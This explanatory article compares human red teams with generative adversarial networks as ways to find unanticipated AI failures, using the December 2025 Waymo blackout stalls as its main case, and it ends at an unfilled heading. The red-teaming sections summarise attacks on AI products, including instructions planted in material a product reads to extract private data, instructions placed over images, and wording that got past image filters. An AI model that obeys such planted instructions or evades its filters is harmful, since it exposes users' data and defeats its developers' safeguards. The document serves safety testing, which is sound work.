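# Human red teams and generative adversarial networks in the search for unanticipated failures of AI systems

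## Unanticipated failures and two ways of looking for them

Engineers build most modern AI systems from records of the past, such as earlier drives, labelled photographs and logs of conversations, and test them largely on similar records. A system that passed every test may still fail in use when it meets a situation the records do not contain. Two main proposals exist for finding such situations before deployment. One is to pay a group of people, called a red team, to imagine them. The other is to have a program search for them. One candidate for the program is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that learns to make new examples resembling its training data. Other learned models have since become candidates as well. Both proposals have defenders, and both have critics who argue that neither can show a system to be safe.

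### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had hundreds of cars in the city. Many stopped with their hazard lights blinking, some before an intersection and some in the middle of one, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

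Waymo's engineers had anticipated dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), posted three days later, explains that the company's cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop and that they crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that Saturday. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote human assistant and waits for the answer before it goes. The assistant looks at the scene and usually answers at once.

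Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars handled the dark junctions for some hours. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above their normal volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for them. Waymo stopped taking rides at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and somebody had to fetch it after the rest. Waymo cautioned that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

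City officials describe a worse afternoon. The head of the Department of Emergency Management told a hearing in March 2026 that trouble with the cars began almost immediately and that her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, once holding for 53 minutes, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked fire crews, including one bound for the substation fire. Its figure of 63 manual retrievals agrees with Waymo's percentage, but its figure of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" does not match Waymo's count of cars and appears to be a count of stops.

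Waymo's cars had a rule for dark signals, but they could still block a city if they asked for help faster than remote assistants could respond. At the hearing, Waymo put the number of these assistants at about 70. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* adds that those 70 serve the whole fleet at any given time, which was more than 2,500 cars according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Suppose each request takes an assistant one minute, so that 70 assistants can clear 70 requests a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, nobody waits long, but if 80 arrive, the line grows by ten every minute for as long as the surge lasts. Each waiting car is standing at a junction, where it slows the traffic and gives other cars a reason to stop. On a normal day, one car's request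 has little to do with another's, so the peaks stay low, but a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same reason to ask for help within the same hour.

CBS News gives a different cause, a failure of mobile-phone service that cut the cars off from their base. Waymo mentions no such loss of contact in its filing. Some cars may well have lost their connection, but a backlog of requests can only form if many requests get through, so lost contact is unlikely to be the only cause.

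Some of this was foreseeable, and some of it had been foreseen. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure "entirely foreseeable" in a post that Smart Cities Dive (2025) quotes, but he wrote it the day after and had the benefit of hindsight. Better evidence comes from a paper that the law professors Matthew Wansley and Bryant Walker Smith circulated on 14 October 2025, two months before the fire, and have since published as *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026). They wanted regulators to make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. According to Smith in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, they called for planning that allowed for lost communications, vehicles obstructing the road and "overwhelmed remote assistants".

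Waymo had planned for dark signals, and it says its confirmation procedure worked well in smaller outages. But it had set up that procedure in its early days, when its service was much smaller, and had not yet adapted it to the fleet of 2025. The company described the combination to the regulator as "a novel challenge". It has since added an alarm for sudden jumps in confirmation requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. These changes address this particular failure, and marking blacked-out regions is not much use when the problem is a holiday crowd. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the mayor asked California for statewide standards on autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies, after gridlock involving Waymo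 cars on the Fourth of July.

### What the records could not show

The *system under test* is the AI system being examined for failures, together with the equipment and people it works with. In the San Francisco case, that means the cars, the data link, the assistants and the managers who decide when to suspend service. A tester who examined only a single car's software might have found nothing wrong. Koopman made a similar point to the press, saying that the trouble appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

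A system's *context* consists of its surroundings, its users, its inputs and what people use its output for. An *unanticipated context* is one that the designers neither specified nor tested, even if someone could have imagined it. By Waymo's account, a city-wide blackout with hundreds of its cars on the road was such a context, although two law professors had imagined something similar.

A *failure mode* is a distinct way of failing, which many different inputs may trigger. The 1,593 stops did not each have a separate failure mode, and bystanders could not have told how many modes there were. Before Waymo explained the stops, Smith listed three possibilities: the cars had lost their wireless connection, they were rejecting whatever the assistants suggested, or the software that queues and assigns requests was handling the overload badly. Any of these would leave a car stopped with its hazard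 lights on, but each would need a different repair.

*Historical data* are the records of past operation from which people build a system, a test set or a generator of new test cases. Waymo had records from more than 100 million miles of driverless operation. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the historical data and those the system meets in use. The shift in December was unusual because almost every individual element was familiar. Cars had encountered dark signals before and assistants had answered questions about them, but the number of cars sending questions at once had changed.

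A test on past records would miss this because the score is an average over only the cases in the test set. If a context is missing from the set, two systems that differ only in that context get the same score, even if one handles it perfectly and the other fails every time. Holding back part of the records for testing is standard practice and a good guard against a system that has merely memorised its training examples, but it does not help here because the held-back records come from the same source and have the same gaps.

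There are two reasons a context can be missing, and only one of them yields to effort. Suppose that a context makes up a share $p$ of the situations that a source of records produces, and that a tester draws $n$ independent cases from it. The chance that none of them shows the context is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

A test set of 10,000 cases will miss a context that occurs once in 100,000 cases about 90% of the time, and a set of a million will almost never miss it. Rare contexts can therefore be found by spending more time and money on collecting cases. But if the context could not have occurred while the records were being collected, such as a large fleet's queue of requests when the fleet was still small, $p$ is zero and the chance of missing it is one, however large $n$ is.

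A system's records can't show whether it will fail in a context they don't cover. It may not fail, since learned systems often work quite well in new situations, and the cars did cross thousands of dark junctions that day.

### Known to whom?

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, either because the design is inadequate for the situation or because people misuse it in ways one could reasonably expect. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Known scenarios that are not hazardous need no further work, and unknown ones that are not hazardous do no harm. Known hazardous scenarios call for a design change or a restriction on use. The developer must discover as many of the unknown hazardous scenarios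 as possible, which moves them into the known group, and then argue that the risk from the rest is acceptably low.

The scheme is useful but doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. Waymo knew about dark signals, which looked harmless given the four-way-stop rule. Smith and Wansley knew that an overload of remote assistants was a possible hazard. The blackout belongs with the unknown hazardous scenarios if "known" means known to the developer and built into its tests. It doesn't if "known" means known to anybody, in which case the developer failed to listen to others rather than to discover the hazard. The definition of an unanticipated context given above is based on the developer's knowledge, because the developer is the one who can act on it before release.

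Unanticipated contexts also differ in what it would take to find them. The December blackout was *a new combination of familiar elements*. Dead signals, a remote-assistance desk and the size of the fleet were all on record somewhere, but someone had to put them together and work out their combined effect. Other contexts contain *a new element*, which has no counterpart in the records. When rental electric scooters spread through American cities around 2018, a detector of pedestrians and cyclists built from earlier street footage had no examples of a person standing upright and moving at the speed of a bicycle. Sometimes people give a system *a new use* while the system and its surroundings stay the same. Smith and Wansley wanted planners to consider, among other things, mass dependence on automated vehicles in an emergency. If a city relies on a taxi service to get people away from a wildfire,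 the service is doing a job for which nobody may have tested it, even though the streets and the software are the same.

These distinctions affect the choice of method. A program might recombine familiar elements well and in great volume. It is much less clear how a program that has only the old records would come up with a scooter or an evacuation.

### Red teams and generative adversarial networks

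The name "red team" comes from American war games of the Cold War, in which one group played the Soviet Union and tried to defeat the blue side's plans. Companies later adopted the practice for computer security, hiring attackers to break into their networks and then fixing the weaknesses they found. Here, a red team means a group assigned to make a system or plan fail and given enough independence to do it.

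The term entered US policy on AI in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order defined AI red-teaming as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. It listed harmful or discriminatory outputs, risks from misuse, and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" among the flaws to look for. The word "unforeseen" brings unanticipated failures within the definition, but they are only one item among several, and a team could satisfy most of the wording by looking for kinds of failure that everybody already expects. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The definition then lost its legal force, but developers continued red-teaming.

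Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN) in 2014. It consists of two neural networks with opposed goals. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an example, such as a picture of a street, and the discriminator is trained to tell generated pictures from real ones. Training each network against the other improves both, and if it goes well, the generated pictures become hard to distinguish from real ones. The generator's opponent is the discriminator, not the system under test, so an ordinary GAN produces plausible examples but has no tendency to produce troublesome ones. To find failures, an engineer has to add a search among the examples the GAN can make for those that the system under test gets wrong. A program that carries out such a search, with a GAN or by other means, is an *automated adversary*.

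In a short 2016 essay called "Red teams", the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered failures so bad that even one is unacceptable. Ordinary training gives a learner almost no practice at avoiding these failures because they almost never come up. Christiano's remedy is a red team that produces the situations in which the learner would fail, before they arise in the real world. People can fill this role, and so can another learned system that is rewarded when the first one fails.

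He also said that the team has to be better than nature at producing the problem cases, where "nature" means whatever supplies the situations once the system is in use. If the red team can bring about a failure whenever nature could, then a system that withstands the team will withstand nature too. The team need not be perfect or list every possible situation to meet this standard, and it has the advantage that situations in ordinary use aren't chosen to cause failures. But there are a great many of them. Waymo's cars were on course for more than 14 million rides in 2025, and each ride exposed them to whatever situations arose. A red team can't test as many, so it has to pick those more likely to cause failures. The standard is also hard to verify, because nobody can check whether a team has met it for failures that neither the team nor nature has yet produced.

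Two years later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and colleagues from universities, companies and policy groups, recommended red teaming, among other measures. They took the idea from computer security and urged AI developers to use it widely, above all for critical systems. The opponent they had in mind was a person with bad intentions who looks for weak spots, whereas nature, in Christiano's account, has no intentions. A developer who prepares for a saboteur has reason to think hard about motive and opportunity, and may therefore overlook an accident such as a substation fire.

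Some hold that people are better searchers because they know how cities, armies and customers behave and can imagine situations that have never been recorded. Others favour GANs and the automated adversaries that came after them, because a machine can try millions of cases without tiring or keeping to the failures that colleagues find interesting. Sceptics argue that both methods can show that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe, so a clean result from either may do harm by reassuring people.

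Much of the disagreement is about four questions. Can a generator trained on past data produce a situation absent from those data? Do human teams actually imagine the failures that later happen, or does it only seem so in hindsight? Do people and machines find different failures, so that a developer would want both, or do they find the same failures and differ only in the resources they need? And can anyone measure the *coverage* of such an exercise, meaning the share of the relevant situations, or of the real failure modes, that it has reached?

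## The case for human red teams

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that will be inaccurate in below-freezing weather because it was trained without any data from such conditions. Anyone who has driven through a northern winter can find the gap in a minute by asking what happens when ice covers the camera, because they know enough about cameras and ice to anticipate the failure without a record of it.

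Advocates of human red teams base their case on knowledge of this kind. Testers know that crowds gather on holidays, that phone networks fill up in an emergency and that teenagers will climb on vehicles that stop for them, and they can combine such facts into a situation that no vehicle log contains. Smith and Wansley reasoned similarly when they warned that remote assistants could be overwhelmed.

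People can also recognise a harm that nobody has defined, whereas an automated test needs someone to write a rule beforehand for telling failures from successes. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), written by members of Microsoft's red team, contrasts the team's work with safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method. Benchmarks measure kinds of harm that people have already named, so they are of little use when a new capability brings a new kind of harm. The team's members also ask whether an output makes them uncomfortable, which is a vague question but one they can ask about any output.

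A human tester can also question the task itself. A program that searches for situations in which a car misjudges a gap in traffic will keep looking for misjudged gaps, while a person may ask why the car waits for a stranger's permission before it moves, or whether it should be on the road during an evacuation. Similarly, Microsoft's red team first asks what damage a product could do where people will use it, then works backwards to how it could cause that damage. The place of use matters because the same language model poses a small risk when it helps fiction writers and a much larger one when it summarises patients' records.

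### From scope to retest

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Britain's online safety regulator, divides a red-teaming exercise into four phases. The organisers assemble a team and set objectives, the team devises and runs attacks, analysts score the results, and the developer acts on the findings. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same sequence from a developer's side, with outside experts as the red team. Both papers cover tests of generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or sound, but most of the steps could also be used to test a car.

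Red teaming starts with a scope and a *threat model*, a statement of what could go wrong, for whom, and through whose action. OpenAI's staff generally choose the first topics, since they have seen early test results and know what a model should be able to do. Outside experts then refine or widen that choice. Ofcom distinguishes targeted exercises, which probe one kind of harm, from open-ended ones, which look for anything unexpected. A targeted exercise may well find a new route to a known harm, but it will probably miss harms that nobody listed beforehand. The threat model doesn't have to include an attacker. Microsoft's testers also play ordinary users who run into trouble by accident, and Bullwinkel and colleagues complain that most research on AI safety assumes bad intentions.

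The organisers then recruit testers. Ofcom lists security hackers and software testers, specialists such as doctors, lawyers and child-safety workers, and engineers who can automate parts of the job. Members of the public can take part through paid online piecework or through bounties, which reward them for each weakness they find. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, offered bounties to hackers who could get forbidden images out of its AI features. One of its safety staff was surprised that many of them knew little about AI but still got past the filters through creativity and persistence. For some harms, local knowledge matters more. When the safety company ActiveFence tested language models in seven languages, its Bengali prompts used the phrases of Bangladeshi nationalist hate speech against Hindus, which a tester relying on a dictionary would probably not have known.

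A red team's access limits what it can find. OpenAI distinguishes four stages at which outsiders may test: before the model has any safeguards, with some of them, with all those built into the model and the product, and after release. Testing an early version gives a good idea of the model's underlying abilities, but later changes may make the findings obsolete. Testing after release covers the actual product, including its monitoring and enforcement, but by then the public is using it too. Microsoft's team prefers to attack whole products. In one operation, it used instructions in a language with little training data to learn the names of a product's internal functions. It then planted instructions in material that the product would read, so that the product wrote a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. A test of the language model alone would have missed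 most of this. Comparable access to a robotaxi service would let a team call the hotline, sit in the assistants' room and hold up a hundred cars at once.

Access to a system is of little use to a red team that isn't free to embarrass its employer. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-team work or something close to it. One of them had tested a weather-prediction system. Managers were at first amused by the weather disasters his team invented and thought of using them for publicity. Then the team got into the back end and paused the sensors that fed the AI, and the defenders, or blue team, had no way to repair the flaw. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he told the researchers.

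During a session, each red team member tries something, watches the response and follows up whatever looks promising. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a chat interface like ChatGPT's encourages people to explore, while a data-labelling form steers them through set tasks. Ofcom suggests using personas, such as a child who comes across eating-disorder material while looking for exercise tips, and another who already has an eating disorder and searches in code words. People tire, and one of Ofcom's interviewees put the saturation point at about 20 hours of reviewing content.

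Red team members record each input and output, the type of problem, how severe it seemed and why. Because a generative model can respond differently to the same input, someone also has to check how often a failure recurs. In a test for gender bias, Microsoft's team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

Somebody must then decide which of the recorded incidents are failures. A common measure is the *attack success rate*, the number of prompts that produced a specified harm divided by the number tried. It suits targeted exercises, where the harm is specified in advance. But because it counts inputs, a thousand rewordings of one trick can raise it without revealing a second failure mode. When a finding is unexpected, OpenAI's staff instead ask whether an existing policy covers the behaviour and, if none does, whether to write a new policy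 or change what they want the model to do. In this way, a red team can add to the developer's definition of failure.

After the report, the developer may retrain the model, add filters, or delay or cancel the release. OpenAI restricted Voice Engine, which produces synthetic speech, after small tests suggested a high risk of misuse. A developer can also turn the findings into repeatable tests. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from its red team and had the language model GPT-4 write many more like them. It then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or adequately reworded the forbidden requests.

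Repairs need testing as well. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through repeated rounds of attack and repair, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks. Some repairs don't work. Ofcom cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, whose testers got just as many false narratives from OpenAI's and Google's chatbots as before, five months after both companies had reportedly strengthened their safeguards.

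### Getting past precedent

A team that simply tries to think of what could go wrong will mostly think of what has gone wrong before. One manager in Ren and colleagues' study told his testers to use their imaginations, reasoning that engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. The advice is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how to imagine new failures. Several methods for doing so exist, most of them older than modern AI, and a driverless-taxi service can illustrate them all.

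One method is to list the assumptions behind a plan and negate each in turn. James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the US military, published a version of this for Army planners in 1993. The planners of a driverless taxi service assume, among other things, that an assistant answers within seconds, that a traffic cone marks roadworks, and that nobody nearby wants the car to stay put. If the last two are false, somebody may use a cone to stop a car. Activists in San Francisco did this in the summer of 2023, immobilising robotaxis by placing cones on their bonnets. Noticing an assumption is harder than negating it, because people seldom write down what they take for granted.

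In the psychologist Gary Klein's *premortem*, a team explains an imagined failure instead of predicting what will happen. Before a plan goes ahead, the leader tells everyone to suppose that it has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons. The members then take turns reading out one reason each until the lists run out, and the planners revise the plan. For the taxi service, the leader might announce that it is next January and the city has just revoked the company's permit. The reasons might include a car that drove over a fire hose, a marathon that trapped forty cars in one neighbourhood, or a software update on New Year's Eve. The exercise makes it easier to voice a doubt, because the leader has asked everyone to find flaws. Writing alone also keeps people from adopting the boss's theory. Neither benefit shows that the reasons will match what later goes wrong.

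Role play puts people inside the situation. One tester plays a firefighter dragging a hose across the street, another plays an assistant with thirty requests on the screen, and a third plays the car and may do only what its written rules allow. The car creeps towards the hose because no rule mentions hoses, and the firefighter has no driver to shout at. The exercise depends on how well the players know their parts. Some of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that they took the user's point of view, but they gave vague and inconsistent answers when the researchers asked whom they were trying to protect.

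A red team that recruits people from unfamiliar settings has to do less pretending. Jutta Treviranus, who directs a centre for inclusive design at OCAD University in Toronto, says she tested models for guiding automated vehicles through intersections. She presented them with a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet, and the models would have run the friend over. The developers then added more examples of people in wheelchairs. According to Treviranus, the new models would have run the friend over with greater confidence, presumably because nearly everyone in the added examples was travelling forwards. The evidence is anecdotal, but anyone who knew the friend could have suggested the test.

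Chemical engineers at the British company ICI used a more laborious method in the 1960s. In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a small group goes through a design one flow at a time and applies a fixed set of guide words to each, such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late". For every deviation that makes sense, the group asks what could cause it and what would follow. Below are some results for one flow, the answers that remote assistants send to waiting cars.

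| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | The car gets no answer | The mobile network fails |
| More | Far more cars than usual need answers | A blackout or a street festival |
| Reverse | The assistant approves a move that a police officer is forbidding | The officer stands outside the camera's view |
| Late | The answer arrives after the scene has changed | A long queue, while pedestrians step into the road |
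| Other than | Someone other than an assistant answers | An intruder has an assistant's password |

Applying the word "more" to this flow leads to the queue of December 2025. That is weak evidence for the method, since anyone who draws up the table today knows about December and will probably pick this flow. But a group that examined the same flow in 2024 would have had to ask the same question, whether or not anyone's experience suggested it. The method is tedious, because a service with 50 flows and seven guide words yields 350 combinations, most of them harmless or meaningless. It also misses anything left out of the diagram, so a group that drew only the car would never have considered the assistants.

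### Defence practice

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), a close relative of HAZOP, is one of the methods in the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of what controls what, including people. For each command on the diagram, they ask what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it would do harm, gave it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or kept it up for too long or too short a time. They then work out how each of these could happen.

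The guidebook includes a case study of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, but before the flight test, a team of experts carried out an STPA. They found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some instructions for passing control between the software and a human were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre for returning the aircraft safely to the human might itself have been unsafe.

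This is good evidence that a structured exercise of the imagination can find hazards that routine review has missed, but weaker evidence for STPA in particular. The guidebook includes no comparison with a second team, so the experts might have found many of the 50 issues by rereading the plans without any special method. The issues were also only potential hazards, and some might never have caused an accident. The Department of Defense itself warns that the quality of the results can vary widely with the analysts' skill and the experts who take part.

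STPA does not require an enemy, but an air force has to expect one that deliberately looks for contexts outside the training data. Such an enemy may use camouflage or decoys without breaking into a computer. The National Academies committee concluded that defences built against known attacks are not effective against novel ones. It wanted red teams, starting with a well-resourced one during development, to find new attacks, and it wanted the Air Force's testers to include those attacks in their tests.

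In 2023, the Air Force lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI nearly as rigorously as it tests other weapons, according to Federal News Network's summary of a National Academies committee's assessment. The committee's report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), proposed a "champion" for AI testing. It advised against giving the job to the official already in charge of data and AI, because testing needs its own expertise. The press release for the report, *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023), listed testing among the areas that need immediate and sustained investment.

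The Pentagon's guidebook recommends that dedicated red teams keep trying to make a system fail after the military has accepted it and put it into service, even though such tests may disrupt operations.

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the military analyst Paul Scharre retells an anecdote from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a sensor to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept along under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The sensor detected none of the eight. Its training data showed people walking, and knowing that was enough for the Marines to work out what to avoid.

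### Large exercises

Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described an early large exercise in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). According to Ofcom, it involved 324 crowdworkers and nearly 40,000 prompts over eight months, with pay of $15 to $20 an hour. The workers chatted with a model, tried to make it produce something harmful on a subject of their choosing, and rated their success. The researchers compared four types of model in three sizes. Larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained on human feedback, while the other types showed no clear trend with size. People who reread the transcripts often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. A small minority of the workers made most of the attacks, so the exercise drew on fewer points of view than the number of conversations suggests.

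In August 2023, the hacker convention DEF CON in Las Vegas opened red teaming to the public. By the organisers' count, 2,244 people attacked eight companies' language models in 50-minute sessions, choosing from 21 challenges and holding more than 17,000 conversations. One student got a model to give 21 as the sum of nine and ten by telling it that this was a joke between them. This was a real failure, but the sum had been a well-known internet joke for years and may have been in the training data. The event brought in many people whom a company would never have hired, but the short sessions and set challenges gave them little chance to find failures that the organisers hadn't thought of.

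Professional teams have more time. By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products. In one, a model that usually refused illegal requests in text often complied when the testers placed the same instructions over an image. In another, they connected a language model to speech software and built an automated phone scammer. They have also played users in distress, such as someone who has just lost a relative, and are working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for judging the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who report this work, count operations rather than failures and are assessing their own team, so their paper is better evidence of what experienced testers think is worth doing than of how much they miss.

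Ren and colleagues heard less flattering accounts of red teaming. Eleven interviewees said that it began only after the software was built, and four said that it sometimes began just before release, when a serious finding would delay the launch. A tester at a social-media company worked from an assigned list of keywords and had no wider goal to discuss. An outside expert received four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make a government chatbot repeat them. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another interviewee said that testers who know how a model was trained look for faults related to that training and become less creative.

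The sample is small, comes from one country and was recruited partly through the interviewees' contacts, and more than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience. So the study can't establish how common such conditions are. Defenders of red teams can fairly reply that these are faults of management, and Ren and colleagues recommend starting earlier and doing research with users. But a customer may learn only that a red team tested the product, which would be true even if it was the team with the keyword list.

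### Findings without precedent

The case for human red teams is strongest if people find failures that no past record could have suggested, but few of the findings above meet that standard. The trick of putting instructions on a picture had a precedent in 2021, when OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple and a model classified it as an iPod. Microsoft's team got into a video-processing product through an outdated component with a familiar weakness, one listed in a public catalogue. Testers of OpenAI's first DALL-E products got sexual images past the filters with "visual synonyms", words for things that look like the forbidden thing. People on internet forums use the same method to get around moderators.

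A better example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can listen and reply in speech. It is supposed to use a preset voice, but red teamers found instances in which it imitated the user's own voice without being asked. Logs of text chatbots couldn't have contained this behaviour. Criminals were already known to copy voices deliberately for fraud, but GPT-4o did it by accident. OpenAI afterwards built an automatic check for departures from the preset voice, which was straightforward once people had heard the problem. Still, the testers don't seem to have imagined this failure in advance; they noticed it while talking to the product. The case is therefore better evidence that people can recognise new harms than that they can foresee them.

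The somersaulting Marines and the backwards wheelchair are different again, because both were missing from the engineers' data but familiar to other people. The aircraft example is similar, since pilots worried about who has control long before neural networks flew anything. Red teams seem to work best when they bring developers knowledge that is ordinary elsewhere but that the developers haven't considered. That is enough for finding unanticipated contexts, which only need to be new to the developer. There is much less evidence that red teams find failures without precedent anywhere, and there may never be much, because once a failure is known, somebody can usually find a precedent for it.

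### Cost, numbers and recruitment

Ahmad and colleagues concede that human red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and that poorer organisations may not be able to do it at scale. Ofcom described a hypothetical first exercise for a social-media company with a new chatbot and many young users. Testing for eating-disorder content alone would take 12 people and 143 working days, with 55 of those days spent running the attacks and the rest spent on preparation, analysis and the report. Each additional kind of harm would need its own exercise, though Ofcom expects a company to get faster with practice.

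Human red teams are inexpensive for a large developer. About 50 experts tested GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each at a reported $100 an hour, or $50,000 to $200,000 in total fees. Defenders add that the developer can turn a finding into an automated test and rerun it cheaply on later versions. This spreads the cost of the finding across versions, but a new version may have new failures, and looking for those costs more money.

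A few dozen people also can't try as many cases as a program can. Ofcom accepts that red teams won't discover every vulnerability, and one of its experts said that a determined attacker may spend hours on a single attempt, which testers often don't have time to do. Supporters of human red teams answer that a failure mode needs finding only once, and that a good idea is worth more than a large number of attempts. Software can then generate variations on that idea. In Ofcom's example, the team writes its first prompts by hand and has a language model turn them into 10,000 variants, and Microsoft's team has written software for similar work. This answer is good when finding the failure depends on an idea, such as putting a cone on a car's bonnet, but poor when a system fails in one case out of 100,000 and that case has no distinguishing feature that a tester could think of.

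The objection that a red team's findings depend on who takes part is harder to answer. Microsoft's testers tried its multilingual Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and found that safety training in English carried over surprisingly well. Speakers of a language with far less training data might have found otherwise, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say this needs further study. The usual remedy is to recruit more widely, but organisers choose experts for the problems they foresee. An organiser who doesn't expect a wheelchair to travel backwards won't think to invite someone who travels that way. Bounties and public events help because the organiser needn't know in advance whose knowledge will matter, but they attract only people with the time and inclination to take part.

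Expertise can also mislead. In Ren and colleagues' study, psychologists advising on a therapy chatbot supplied standard questionnaires, but many users were confused or dissatisfied when the chatbot asked them the questions. The psychologists knew their patients well but had little experience of how people behave with a chatbot.

The work also drives some people away. Several of Ren and colleagues' interviewees had to look at violent or pornographic output without psychological support from their employers. At one company, men who disliked checking AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. Ahmad and colleagues also expect a shortage of qualified people, because judging whether a more capable model's answer is dangerous takes knowledge that fewer people have.

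## The case for generative adversarial networks

Advocates of GANs focus on rare failures that a human tester would have no basis for guessing. A trained generator can produce millions of realistic situations without anyone having to imagine them first. An adversarial objective that rewards failures of the system under test can steer the generator towards situations that cause them.

An ordinary GAN can do only the first half of this because its generator trains against a discriminator, not the system under test.

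### The GAN objective

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to a gang of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on the same quantity, which the discriminator $D$ raises and the generator $G$ lowers:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

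Here $z$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a fixed distribution $p_z$, and $G(z)$ is the example that the generator makes from it. $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that $x$ came from the training data. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over real examples in the first term and over generated ones in the second. The first term is highest when the discriminator gives real examples a probability near 1, and the second is highest when it gives generated examples a probability near 0. The generator affects only the second term, which it can lower by making examples that the discriminator gives a high probability of being real.

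Suppose the discriminator gives every real picture 0.9 and every generated picture 0.1. The sum is $\log 0.9 + \log 0.9$, or about −0.21. If the generator improves until the discriminator gives every picture 0.5, the sum falls to $2\log 0.5$, or about −1.39.

In practice, training alternates between small adjustments to each network. Early on, the discriminator rejects the generator's crude output so confidently that changes to the generator barely affect the second term. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which leads to the same end point but provides a stronger training signal at the start.

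For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ measures how common $x$ is in the source of the training data and $p_g(x)$ how common it is in the generator's output. If a kind of street scene is three times as common in the data as in the output, this discriminator gives it 0.75. With the best discriminator in place, the sum reaches its lowest value only when the two distributions are identical. $D^*$ is then ½ everywhere, so the discriminator does no better than a coin toss. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training gets there, but only for networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real training often falls short, and the generator may end up making only a few kinds of example.

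Even a perfect GAN would be a limited tester, because it would produce each kind of situation only as often as the source of its training data does. A scene that occurs once in 100,000 records would also occur once in 100,000 generated scenes. A GAN makes it easy to increase $n$ in the earlier formula for the chance of missing a context, but it does not change $p$.

A search for failures has to involve the system under test. Engineers have done this by searching among the examples a trained generator can make, by adding the system's error to the generator's *loss* (the quantity that training reduces), and by retraining the generator during testing on the cases that came closest to failure.

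### Searching the latent space

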